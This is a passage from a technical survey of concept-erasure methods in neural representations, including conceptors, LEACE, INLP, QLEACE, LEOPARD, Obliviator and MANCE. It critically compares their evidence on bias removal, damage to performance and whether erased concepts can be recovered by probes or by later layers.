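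*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stronger control, a random edit with the same energy as the LEACE edit. The study erased three concepts from BERT, one layer at a time, and ran five tasks to check whether each edit harmed only the abilities that depend on its concept. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. However, the test ranks pairs, so if chance is 50%, the unedited BERT was only nine points above chance. On average across the deeper layers, erasing negation slightly improved the score.

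Another way to measure damage is to test an ability that should not need the removed concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removed syntactic information from the activations of models trained to translate sentences or convert them into formal representations of their meaning. It then probed the edited activations for the Japanese translations of individual English content words, which do not depend on syntax. The probe's performance fell only slightly, which shows that the information about word meaning survived, but not that the model's later layers could still use it.

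### Conceptor debiasing of BERT and GPT

The main evidence on using conceptors to remove concepts from language models comes from *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*. The researchers collected BERT's activations for gendered words in ordinary sentences, fitted a conceptor to them, and applied the conceptor's negation to BERT's output vectors.

The measure of bias was SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test. SEAT places words in simple sentences and compares the sentences' vectors. For example, it tests whether sentences about occupations are more similar to sentences with male words or to sentences with female words. A score of 0 means no difference, and the overall score is the average absolute score on six gender tests. The measure of damage was GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks.

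| Edit to BERT | SEAT (bias) | GLUE (ability) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 77.74 |
| Negated conceptor | 0.311 | 79.51 |
| Conceptors trained inside BERT | 0.280 | 76.71 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 76.76 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 77.81 |

SentenceDebias is a hard projection that deletes a gender direction from sentence vectors. INLP reduced measured bias the most but lowered the GLUE score by about one point. The negated conceptor halved the bias and had the highest GLUE score.

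The comparison favours the conceptor in one respect, because the researchers tried several corpora, word lists and filters for unusual words, and the table shows the combination that worked best on SEAT itself. Scores with the same corpus were typically between 0.35 and 0.40. The INLP and SentenceDebias figures come from a 2022 comparison by another team, so the methods were not all fitted to the same data.

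The gain on GLUE is also only weak evidence that the edit improves BERT, because BERT is trained further on each GLUE task, which lets its weights adapt to the edit, and because results vary between training runs.

The same approach worked less well on larger models without tuning. It lowered the SEAT score from 0.332 to 0.207 in BERT-large, from 0.812 to 0.639 in GPT-2 Large and from 0.940 to 0.833 in GPT-J. With tuning, it lowered the smallest GPT-2's SEAT score from 0.285 to 0.095. GLUE scores for all four models changed by less than 0.15 points.

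### A different result on pronouns

SEAT measures similarity between vectors, so the researchers also tested how BERT interprets pronouns. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a particular occupation. The pronoun matches the gender stereotype in half of the sentences, such as "her" for a nurse, and contradicts it in the other half. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

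| Edit to BERT | Male, matches stereotype | Male, against | Female, matches stereotype | Female, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 58.9 | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Negated conceptor | 69.5 | 48.1 | 52.8 | 20.1 |
| Conceptors trained inside BERT | 41.0 | 39.3 | 57.6 | 56.6 |

Applying the negated conceptor to BERT reduced the average gap between male and female pronouns, which the paper calls skew, from 38.3 to 22.3. But it raised the average gap between sentences that match the stereotype and those that go against it from 11.2 to 27.0. The paper describes this increase as acceptable because the two gaps tend to trade off. For someone who wants BERT to stop relying on stereotypes, though, the edit more than doubled the relevant gap, even though the SEAT score improved.

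The trained version did better on both measures, with a skew of 17.0 and a stereotype gap that the paper gives as 4.1, although the F1 scores in the table imply 1.35. However, the skew now favours female pronouns, and the scores for male pronouns fell by about 20 to 25 points.

### The dispute over BERT

In 2019, Karve and colleagues found that negated conceptors worked inconsistently on BERT. Two of the three researchers also worked on the later paper, which rejects that conclusion and attributes the inconsistent results to the word lists used to fit the conceptors.

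The new experiments support part of this explanation, since results varied with the words and the sentences that contained them. The Brown Corpus, a collection of texts in many genres, worked best, and Reddit posts worked by far the worst. Removing unusual words from the lists often helped, but keeping only 82 of about 2,000 words did not.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better word lists, because the later study made other changes too. It averaged the vectors of words that BERT splits into several tokens, which earlier work with conceptors had not done. The team also mentions in a footnote that it fixed coding issues, but gives no details.

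### Conceptors inside the network

For the trained version, the researchers placed a negated conceptor after each layer of BERT and continued training the whole model. They then separated the effect of the conceptors from the effect of the new weights:

| Conceptors in the layers | Weights | SEAT |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0.620 |
| Yes | Original | 0.336 |
| No | New | 0.592 |
| Yes | New | 0.280 |

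Most of the reduction in bias required running the model with the conceptors. Without them, the new weights had little effect, so the extra training alone did not remove BERT's reliance on the bias. Bias was lowest early in training and later rose again, possibly because the model relearned it. The score of 0.280 therefore depends on stopping training before the bias rose.

The team also combined conceptors for gender and race with AND, and tested the result on biases that involve both. The combination lowered the average score from 0.673 to 0.434, while the gender conceptor alone lowered it to 0.613 and the race conceptor alone to 0.635. This is surprising, because negating the AND of two conceptors removes less than negating either one alone. The paper's table gives the gender and race conceptors identical scores on all five tests but different averages, so at least one row must contain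 an error.

### Keeping one concept while suppressing another

Researchers can design a single edit to keep one concept and suppress a related one. In May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B by combining a conceptor for abortion with the negation of one for LGBTQ rights. They wrote 300 multiple-choice questions, such as what the federal government's top priority should be. One answer to each question concerned both topics, one only abortion, one only LGBTQ rights, and one neither. They read the model's probability for each answer without having it write any text.

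The combined edit raised the average probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. The abortion conceptor alone raised the abortion-only probability to 0.25, so most of the increase did not depend on suppressing the LGBTQ concept. Answers about both topics also involve that concept, so 0.22 understates how much of it remained.

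A second test was meant to keep sentiment and suppress politics. The edit raised the probability of the sentiment-only answer from 0.27 to 0.33, but it did not clearly suppress politics, since the politics-only answer stayed close to its original 0.28. The increase came mainly from the neutral answer, whose probability fell from 0.20 to 0.12.

Both tests used a single model and the best settings for each method, and neither measured the effect on the model's other abilities. The paper does report how often steering produced degenerate output, judged by answer length as described earlier. However, those figures come from experiments that amplified a concept, like most of the study:

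| Method | Settings with degenerate output |
|---|---|
| Adding the average activation | 58% |
| Adding a difference between averages | 30% |
| Conceptor, replacement | 38% |
| Conceptor, interpolation | 13% |

The paper's introduction compares the best conceptor result, 13%, with the worst result from adding a vector, 58%. But the replacement version of the conceptor produced degenerate output more often than adding a difference between averages did. The length criterion misses short answers that make no sense.

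### Deleting harmful content

Hard projection can make harmful answers less likely, but it often makes harmless ones less likely too. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* measures both effects for CALM, a method that whitens the last layer's activations and then deletes directions associated with harmful answers. The researchers calculated the model's perplexity on a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt. They wanted perplexity to rise for the harmful answer and stay low for the harmless one.

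The table shows results for the version of Llama 3 8B not trained to follow instructions. The last column is the share of prompts for which the model gave the harmful answer the higher probability.

| Directions deleted | Harmless perplexity | Harmful perplexity | Harmful answer more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 3.92 | 77.9% |
| 5 | 5.91 | 4.56 | 74.9% |
| 10 | 7.64 | 7.87 | 55.0% |
| 20 | 10.55 | 12.87 | 44.7% |

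Deleting 20 directions with whitening doubled the perplexity of harmless answers and more than tripled that of harmful ones. ProFS, an earlier method without whitening, raised the perplexity of harmless answers about as much with 20 directions, to 10.41, but raised that of harmful answers only to 9.88. Whitening therefore improved the trade-off in this model.

The benefit did not carry over to every model. In the instruction-tuned Llama, deleting 20 directions slightly increased the share of prompts for which the harmful answer was more likely, from 22.4% to 25.4%. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, deleting two directions was enough to raise harmful perplexity from 6.36 to 79.05, but deleting five raised perplexity above 150.

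### When behaviour survives removal

Deleting a representation sometimes barely affects the behaviour it seems to control. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for 55 kinds of harmful content, such as employment scams and data theft. They deleted all 55 probe directions at five layers and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses rose only from 89% to 91%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 55% to 51%.

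The probes help explain the small effect. Their 55 directions were so similar that, in all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. Deleting all of them therefore removed little more than deleting one. When Shah and colleagues trained new probes after deleting the first direction for each kind of harm, the new probes were highly accurate, so the activations still contained information about the harms.

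Pushing activations away from the shared direction worked much better than deleting it. At the best setting, every response to the harmful prompts was safe, though stronger pushes somewhat reduced accuracy on MMLU. *MidSteer* found a similar pattern when removing the concept of horses: full erasure changed little, but larger edits suppressed the topic. Both results suggest that an edit can change behaviour by moving activations somewhere unusual, even when deleting the same information does not.

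A probe can also rely on information that the model hardly uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers asked a model whether statements were true and ranked the features by their importance to a probe and to the model's own answer. Deleting features that mattered to both changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

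In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a small language model often chose a name that had already appeared in a sentence when it should have chosen the other one. The researchers found a direction that showed whether a name was repeated. Removing the component along that direction lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times the component lowered it to 23.0%, although the researchers had expected removal to help. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to have used the direction, but not to make the mistake that the researchers were trying to correct.

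Unchanged behaviour after an edit is informative only if the edit removed the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an edit at layer 24 that left a binary signal related to truth almost fully readable, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. Editing layer 32 lowered the score to about 0.6 at some settings, but not consistently. The researchers therefore call their behavioural result uninterpretable rather than negative.

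Deleting a direction often removes only part of the related behaviour. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) studied directions for 20 languages and found that deleting a language's direction left at least half of the related behaviour intact. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, so deleting one also removed part of the others. The effect remained when the researchers first made the target direction perpendicular to the other 19, which suggests that it did not come from damage to the other languages.

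Deleting one direction can remove most of a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examines a failure it calls derailing in an 80-layer model. The researchers fitted a direction at layer 40 and deleted it at every layer. In two tests of 50 responses each, the number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. When they deleted a random direction instead, the counts were 19 and 23.

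That edit also changed the text of every response, including those that had not derailed. The count of derailed responses does not show whether the others became worse. An experiment should therefore include both a random edit and a separate test of quality.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give up correct answers under pressure. As another control, the researchers also delete a direction that failed their earlier tests. If that changed the behaviour too, the edit would probably be disturbing the model in a general way. Deleting a direction can also change a model's first answer, so they compare only questions that the model initially answers correctly both with and without the edit.

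### Comparing conceptors with INLP and LEACE

In October 2026, Razdan and Balamurugan compared the conceptor edit, LEACE and INLP on the same seven traits in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used five pairs of opposing instructions and twenty questions for each trait. Newly trained probes detected the traits as well after the conceptor edit as before it, but much less well after LEACE or INLP.

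This result does not show which method offers the better trade-off, because it compares a mild conceptor edit with complete deletion. The accuracy of a retrained probe also does not measure how an edit changes a model's text or how much it harms the model's other abilities.

The BERT results above also compare a conceptor with INLP. INLP had the lower SEAT score and the conceptor had the higher GLUE score, but the scores came from different teams and the conceptor settings were chosen using SEAT scores. The results therefore do not show which method would damage BERT less if both reduced bias by the same amount.

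Other studies change one part of the method at a time. Liu and colleagues compared shrinking directions in word vectors with deleting them. Both edits chose directions by variance, without labels, and shrinking usually gave better similarity scores. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) compares two hard-removal methods on text embeddings, which represent whole documents as vectors. LEACE used labels to remove features such as a document's language. The other method deleted the directions of greatest variance, which helped less consistently and strongly reduced scores on MTEB, a broad set of tests for text embeddings.

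A conceptor shrinks directions, which did better than deleting them in the first comparison, but it chooses them by variance, which did worse than using labels in the second. LEACE uses labels to choose directions and then deletes them. It is therefore unclear from the two studies which method would work better, and the answer may depend on the concept. In the court summaries that *The Medium Is Not the Message* examines, the direction of greatest variance separated German texts from French ones, so a conceptor would shrink that difference strongly. It would have much less effect on a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

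A fair test would adjust the conceptor's aperture and LEACE's strength until both reduced the same behaviour equally, then compare the damage to performance on unrelated tasks. No published experiment appears to do this in a language model.

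## Whether an erased concept can be recovered

Activations may still contain a concept after an edit stops the model from expressing it. Someone who receives the edited activations can train a new classifier to detect the concept, and the model's later layers can recompute it from what remains. A graded edit leaves a weaker copy of the concept. A hard edit leaves no linear trace in the data used to fit the edit, but it can leave differences that a nonlinear classifier can detect.

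### Rescaling after a graded edit

A negated conceptor is invertible, so anyone who knows its matrix can undo it. A linear probe can recover the concept without the matrix by learning the necessary weights from labelled examples of the edited activations.

Suppose a concept lies along one direction, with class means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The best probe is right 84.1% of the time. If an edit keeps 10% of the component along this direction, the means become 0.1 and −0.1, and the standard deviation becomes 0.1. The classes overlap as much as before, so a probe with weights ten times as large is still right 84.1% of the time.

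Adding random noise after the edit prevents a full recovery. If the edit keeps a fraction k of the component and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the means are k and −k, but the standard deviation within each class rises to √(k² + σ²). The best possible accuracy is then

Φ(k/√(k² + σ²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The table compares this concept with another one that has the same means and spread but lies along a direction that the edit does not shrink.

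| Noise σ | Concept shrunk to 10% | Concept not shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.4% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 76.0% |

With σ = 0.3, the noise lowers accuracy by 22 points on the shrunk concept and by only one point on the other. Noise of size σ after the edit does as much harm as noise of size σ/k before it, so shrinking a direction makes it more vulnerable to noise. The developer has to draw new noise each time because a probe can subtract a fixed offset. Even new noise gives limited protection if an attacker can get many noisy copies of the same activation. Averaging 100 copies reduces the noise from 0.3 to 0.03 and raises accuracy from 62.4% to 83.1%.

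Rounding has a similar effect. Many language models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If other features give an entry a value of 100 and the shrunk concept adds or subtracts 0.1, both results round to 100. If they give it a value of 100.2, the results are 100.3 and 100.1, which round to different numbers, 100.5 and 100. Over many activations, the rounding error therefore behaves roughly like noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. In a 32-bit format, numbers of this size are less than 0.00001 apart, so the concept would have to be shrunk far more before rounding hid it.

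Researchers often train probes with a penalty on large weights, which also makes rescaling harder. Suppose a least-squares probe reads one direction in which the activations have variance v and covariance s with the label. If training adds κ times the squared weight to the average squared error, the probe's weight, expressed in terms of the original activation, is

s/(v + κ/k²).

Keeping 10% of a direction therefore has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times larger. The probe gives less extreme scores and relies more on directions that the edit shrank less.

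This may barely affect accuracy, though. In the worked example with two entries, a retrained probe identifies gender with 87.6% accuracy after either conceptor edit. As the penalty grows without limit, accuracy falls only to 87.4% for the conceptor fitted to all the data and to 84.1% for the one fitted to the class means. An attacker can also avoid the effect by whitening the edited activations first. Whitening gives the same points before and after an invertible edit, apart from a rotation, and rotations don't change a penalty on squared weights, so the penalised probe makes the same predictions as it would without the edit.

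Training a probe too briefly can also make a graded edit look stronger than it is. With plain gradient descent, a probe learns a direction shrunk to 10% of its original size about 100 times more slowly than it would at full size. The concept may therefore still be present even if the probe's accuracy is low after a fixed number of steps. Training the probe for longer or whitening the activations gives a better test of whether the concept is gone.

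### Differences in spread after a hard edit

Rescaling cannot recover a direction that an edit has set to zero. But INLP, mean projection and LEACE leave most directions in place, and two classes with equal means along those directions can still differ in spread.

Suppose one direction remains, both classes are normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are 2 and 6. A linear probe can do no better than chance, but a probe that uses the absolute value can, because large absolute values are more common in the second class. The best threshold is 1.82. About 80% of the first class falls below it and 46% of the second class above it, so accuracy is about 63% when the classes are equal in size.

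Real activations have hundreds or thousands of directions, and a nonlinear classifier can combine small differences in many of them. This may explain why a small neural network still identified a word's gender bias with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance.

He and colleagues found an even larger contrast in photographs of faces. They used LEACE to remove attributes such as smiling from the vectors of four image models, then trained new attackers on vectors from people whose photographs they had not used to fit the edit. Averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, the linear attacker had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 across the four models, close to the chance level of 0.5, and a small neural network had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90.

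### How later layers rebuild a concept

A transformer's later layers are nonlinear too, so they can turn a difference in spread back into a difference in means. For instance, a feed-forward network can compute the absolute value of x by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x). In the example with variances of 2 and 6, the absolute value averages 1.13 in the first class and 1.95 in the second. If the layer writes this value into the residual stream, a linear probe can recover the concept.

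In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) observed the concept of a galaxy's spatial extent returning after erasure in AION-1, a transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They measured spatial extent by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small circular aperture. They fitted LEACE to the output of the first of the model's 12 blocks, used it to edit every token's activation there, and ran the other blocks as usual. At each stage, they trained a new linear probe on the average activation of the galaxy's tokens.

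The table shows the probe's R², the share of the variation in spatial extent that it could predict, on galaxies not used for fitting.

| Stage | Without erasure | After LEACE at block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| End of the model | 0.936 | 0.913 |

After a single attention step, the concept was almost as readable as it would have been without the edit. LEACE had erased the concept only from the average over tokens, so individual tokens could still contain information about spatial extent. Attention weights tokens by their contents, so it can produce a new average from which the concept can be read. Zhang and colleagues point out that they can't determine from their probes whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

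A linear probe could read spatial extent again almost immediately after it was erased, but the rebuilt concept did not fully replace the original. The researchers also probed for redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance that the model predicts more accurately when it has an image. Erasing spatial extent lowered the redshift probe's R² from 0.820 to 0.715 at the first block. By the end of the model, R² had recovered only to 0.865, below the 0.918 measured without the edit and the 0.908 measured after a control edit fitted to shuffled labels.

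The model also stored spatial extent in several places. The first block has 12 attention heads, which process the tokens in parallel. Probes predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.767 from the best head's output alone and 0.771 from the outputs of the other 11 heads together. Setting the best head's output to zero changed the R² of the model's redshift predictions by less than 0.002.

AION-1 uses the same kind of attention as language models, though it is not one itself, so a developer who erases a concept at one layer of a language model should also probe the later layers to check whether the concept can be recovered there. Concept scrubbing addresses this problem by erasing the concept at every layer, but it does much more damage.

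### Leakage within task groups

A concept can also remain readable to someone who knows another fact about the person. In the earlier example with surgeons and nurses, LEACE left a profession entry of 0.2 for male surgeons and 1.8 for female surgeons. For nurses, the entry was −1.8 for men and −0.2 for women. The entry averages zero for each gender, so gender is linearly guarded. But someone who knows that a person is a surgeon can tell their gender from this entry with certainty, while a guess based only on profession would be right 90% of the time.

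The covariance between the activation and the concept shows why this happens. If the task has two groups, that covariance is

s = (1 − q)s₀ + qs₁ + q(1 − q)am.

Here q is the share of the data in the second group, and s₀ and s₁ are the covariances within the two groups. The number a is how much more common the concept is in the second group, and the vector m is the difference between the groups' mean activations. LEACE makes s zero. If the task and the concept are correlated and the groups still have different means, the last term is not zero, so s₀ and s₁ cannot both be zero. Because of the same effect, a refitted profession classifier restored much of the gap between men and women in the biography experiment.

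He and colleagues measured this leakage on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was whether the patient had a chest tube. The two are strongly correlated, since 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. The team used vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They fitted the edits to one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third.

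They also designed a variant, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), to remove the concept within each group. It deletes the directions s₀ and s₁ and leaves the last term unchanged. Fitting it requires labels for both the diagnosis and the tube, but the finished edit is a single affine map that works on new activations without labels.

The table gives AUC scores. The attackers in the second and third rows are given each patient's diagnosis, and their scores measure how well they detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The best attacker is either logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

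| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, best attacker without diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

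After LEACE, an attacker who sees only the edited vectors can still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. A common check would have missed this leakage. It compares the attacker's overall AUC, 0.804, with the AUC from predicting the tube using the diagnosis alone, 0.886. Because the attacker does worse, the vectors seem to contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

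TC-LEACE did not reduce this leakage by much, but it did far less damage than LEACE, lowering the linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs by 0.042 compared with 0.176. Its proof covers only linear probes within each group of the fitting data. When the researchers fitted the edits to the same vectors they released, logistic regression had AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE had no such advantage on new patients, probably in part because each fit had only about 100 examples of a tube without a collapsed lung.

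A third edit, which, like the oracle version of LEACE, uses the true tube labels, made the leakage worse. After this edit, a neural network's AUC for detecting tubes within a diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the original vectors across three image models.

Another way to limit damage to the task is to separate the two concepts before erasing one of them. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how much harder one concept becomes to predict after LEACE removes the other. They then train a transformation of the activations to reduce this interference before applying an existing erasure method. Compared with erasure alone, this raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 21.89 points on average and left about the same amount of the erased concept.

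### Equalising means and covariances

Methods for stopping nonlinear probes differ in how much of the classes' distributions they try to match. Quadratic LEACE (QLEACE) adds the least to LEACE, matching the classes' covariance matrices as well as their means.

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), Quirke and Belrose prove that giving every class the same mean and covariance matrix stops quadratic probes, whose scores can include squares of entries and products of two entries. The argument is the same as for linear probes, because a quadratic score's average within a class depends only on that class's mean and covariance matrix. Cubic and more complex probes may still succeed.

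QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class so that all classes have the same mean and covariance, which it chooses to make the edit as small as possible. In the example with variances of 2 and 6, the standard deviations are 1.41 and 2.45, and the best common value is their average, 1.93. The edit multiplies activations in the first class by 1.37 and those in the second by 0.79, giving a mean squared edit of 0.27. Both classes are normally distributed, so matching their means and variances makes their distributions identical, and no probe can do better than chance.

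However, choosing the right map requires each activation's true class, so the edit can add information about the class, as the oracle version of LEACE can. For example, if all the original values were whole numbers, the edited values would be multiples of 1.37 in one class and multiples of 0.79 in the other. A flexible classifier could then tell the classes apart by the spacing of their values.

Quirke and Belrose saw signs of this when they edited image datasets and trained neural networks from scratch to classify the images. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly after QLEACE. Two more advanced kinds of network also learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the original images. The researchers call this backfiring.

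They also tested a version that doesn't need labels. It first applies LEACE, then deletes the directions along which the class covariances differ most. Because it treats every activation the same way, it cannot add information about the class, but it no longer guarantees protection against quadratic probes. In some convolutional networks, it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. The researchers conclude that existing quadratic erasure methods are unreliable.

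### Matching whole distributions

If the edited activations have exactly the same distribution in every class, no classifier can recover the concept from them. LEOPARD and Obliviator both aim for this, and they measure the remaining difference with a kernel, a function that gives each pair of activations a similarity score. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)),

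where σ now sets the distance over which similarity fades. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², is the average similarity of two examples from the first class, plus the same average for the second class, minus twice the average similarity between the classes. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the example with variances of 2 and 6, let σ = 2. The average similarity is 0.707 within the first class, 0.5 within the second and 0.577 between them. The MMD² is 0.707 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.577 = 0.052, so it detects a difference that the means do not show.

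LEOPARD looks for the orthogonal projection that makes the MMD² as small as possible. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, write the projection as UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and use gradient descent to minimise

MMD² + γ‖UᵀU − I‖².

The second term, weighted by γ, pushes the columns toward being perpendicular unit vectors. After training, the method replaces the result with the nearest exact projection, which can undo a little of the erasure.

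The rank r is the number of dimensions the edit keeps. Lowering r removes more of the concept but also more of everything else, so the researcher chooses r to balance removal against damage. In the one-dimensional example, QLEACE could match the classes by rescaling them, but a projection would have to delete the direction.

Saillenfest and Lemberger present orthogonal projection as a way to preserve distances between activations. It preserves the distance between two activations only when their difference lies entirely within the dimensions the projection keeps. Otherwise, it moves them closer together.

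Reducing the MMD² does not ensure that the class means match exactly, so a second version of LEOPARD first deletes the directions that LEACE would delete. This makes the means equal, and later projections keep them equal, so the combined edit has LEACE's guarantee against linear probes on the fitting data. Protection against nonlinear probes is not guaranteed, because training lowers the MMD² but may not bring it to zero.

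Obliviator replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) measures the remaining information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the squared size of the covariance between nonlinear features of the activation and of the label. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the label are independent.

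For a concept with two classes, HSIC is a constant multiple of MMD² if both use the same kernel for activations. Similarly, in the linear case, the covariance with the label is a multiple of the difference between the class means. LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore have almost the same objective for such concepts, but Obliviator can transform activations nonlinearly, while LEOPARD only deletes directions.

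Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

1. Train a network that lowers the HSIC between its output and the unwanted concept, while keeping the output's HSIC with the original activations high. If task labels are available, the network also keeps its HSIC with the task high.
2. Choose new coordinates that make the information worth keeping easier to use in the next round, without making the concept easier to read.

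Akbari and colleagues continued erasing until the accuracy of their nonlinear probes was close to chance. At each round, they reported the highest accuracy among several probes. They removed gender from biographies and race, as indicated by dialect, from tweets. On BERT activations without fine-tuning, the best earlier method still left probes 8 to 12 points above chance. After fine-tuning on the main task, the gap rose to 12 to 14 points.

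The damage depended on the data and on whether the edit could use task labels. With these labels, Obliviator removed race from the tweets with little loss of accuracy on sentiment. In the biographies, removing gender reduced accuracy on professions more for BERT and only a little for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Perfect erasure always removes some information about the activation, but the difference between the models suggests that much of the damage to a particular task depends on how the model represents the two concepts.

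An HSIC of exactly zero over the whole population would mean that no probe could recover the concept. But Obliviator's training only lowers an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample, so its protection has been shown only against the probes that the researchers tried. Its output can also have a different number of entries from its input, and *MANCE* points out that a developer can't always put such a vector back into the model. This matters less for a hospital that shares vectors than for someone editing a running model.

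### Following the gradient of a nonlinear probe

MANCE uses a neural network to find what remains of a concept and removes it in small steps. Its designers assume that natural activations lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Moving an activation along this surface should do less harm than moving it to a place where the model's activations never occur. For a concept with two classes, *MANCE* describes the method as follows:

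1. Train a neural network to read the concept from the activations.
2. For each activation, find the direction in which the network's output changes fastest.
3. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations. Keep only the part of the direction that lies along the main directions in which these neighbours vary, and give more weight to directions in which they vary more.
4. Subtract some of the activation's component along the resulting direction, but move the activation by at most 10% of its average distance from those neighbours.
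5. Repeat for 60 rounds, training a new network every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with two hard edits. LEACE makes the class means equal, and a second projection deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most.

The researchers tested the methods in 119 settings: 80 used photographs of faces, and 39 paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety). For each concept to be removed, they chose another to preserve, such as profession when removing gender. They limited how much accuracy on the preserved concept could fall, then compared how much of the target concept each method left.

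The table shows average results for the language models. Leakage is the score of a newly trained neural network minus the score from always guessing the most common answer, in points. The number in brackets is how many of the 39 settings stayed within the limit.

| Method | Leakage, at most 1 point lost | Leakage, at most 5 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
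| LEACE and covariance step | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

Deleting two more directions after LEACE roughly halved the leakage on average, so differences in covariance seem to account for much of what LEACE left behind. The results varied widely between concepts. For sycophancy, the neural network already performed at chance after LEACE and the covariance step. For gender and safety, those steps left 14.8 and 11.5 points of leakage, which MANCE++ reduced to 1.0 and 0.2.

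MANCE++ performed worse on photographs when the attributes to preserve were closely related to the one it removed, as lipstick is to gender. It lost at most one point of accuracy on 19 of 40 attributes, while Obliviator did so on 2.

These results probably make MANCE++ look somewhat better than it is. For each setting, the researchers chose the round with the least leakage using the same test data on which they reported it. With 2,400 test examples, chance alone shifts a measured accuracy by about one point, so picking the best of up to 60 rounds can make a small leak look like none. LEACE produces only one edit, so its results don't benefit from this selection. The network that measured leakage was also weaker than the one MANCE used to find the concept (128 hidden units and 200 training steps, compared with 512 and 800), so a larger one might recover more.

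The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because one table in *MANCE* lists all 39 of its settings as within the one-point limit and another lists only 13.

The researchers tested whether staying near natural activations helps by running MANCE++ without this constraint. Leakage rose to between 5.7 and 10 points, depending on the limit. This version also used one fixed step size for every activation, instead of limiting each step by the distance to nearby activations, so some of the difference may come from steps that were too large.

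MANCE is also slower than LEACE. Removing gender from one model's activations on a single GPU took about eight minutes with MANCE and four seconds with LEACE, and MANCE has to search for neighbours again for each new activation. LEACE and the covariance step have proofs about class means, but the rest of MANCE++ has no guarantee. The leakage scores were measured with a particular probe, so they do not show that the concept is unrecoverable.
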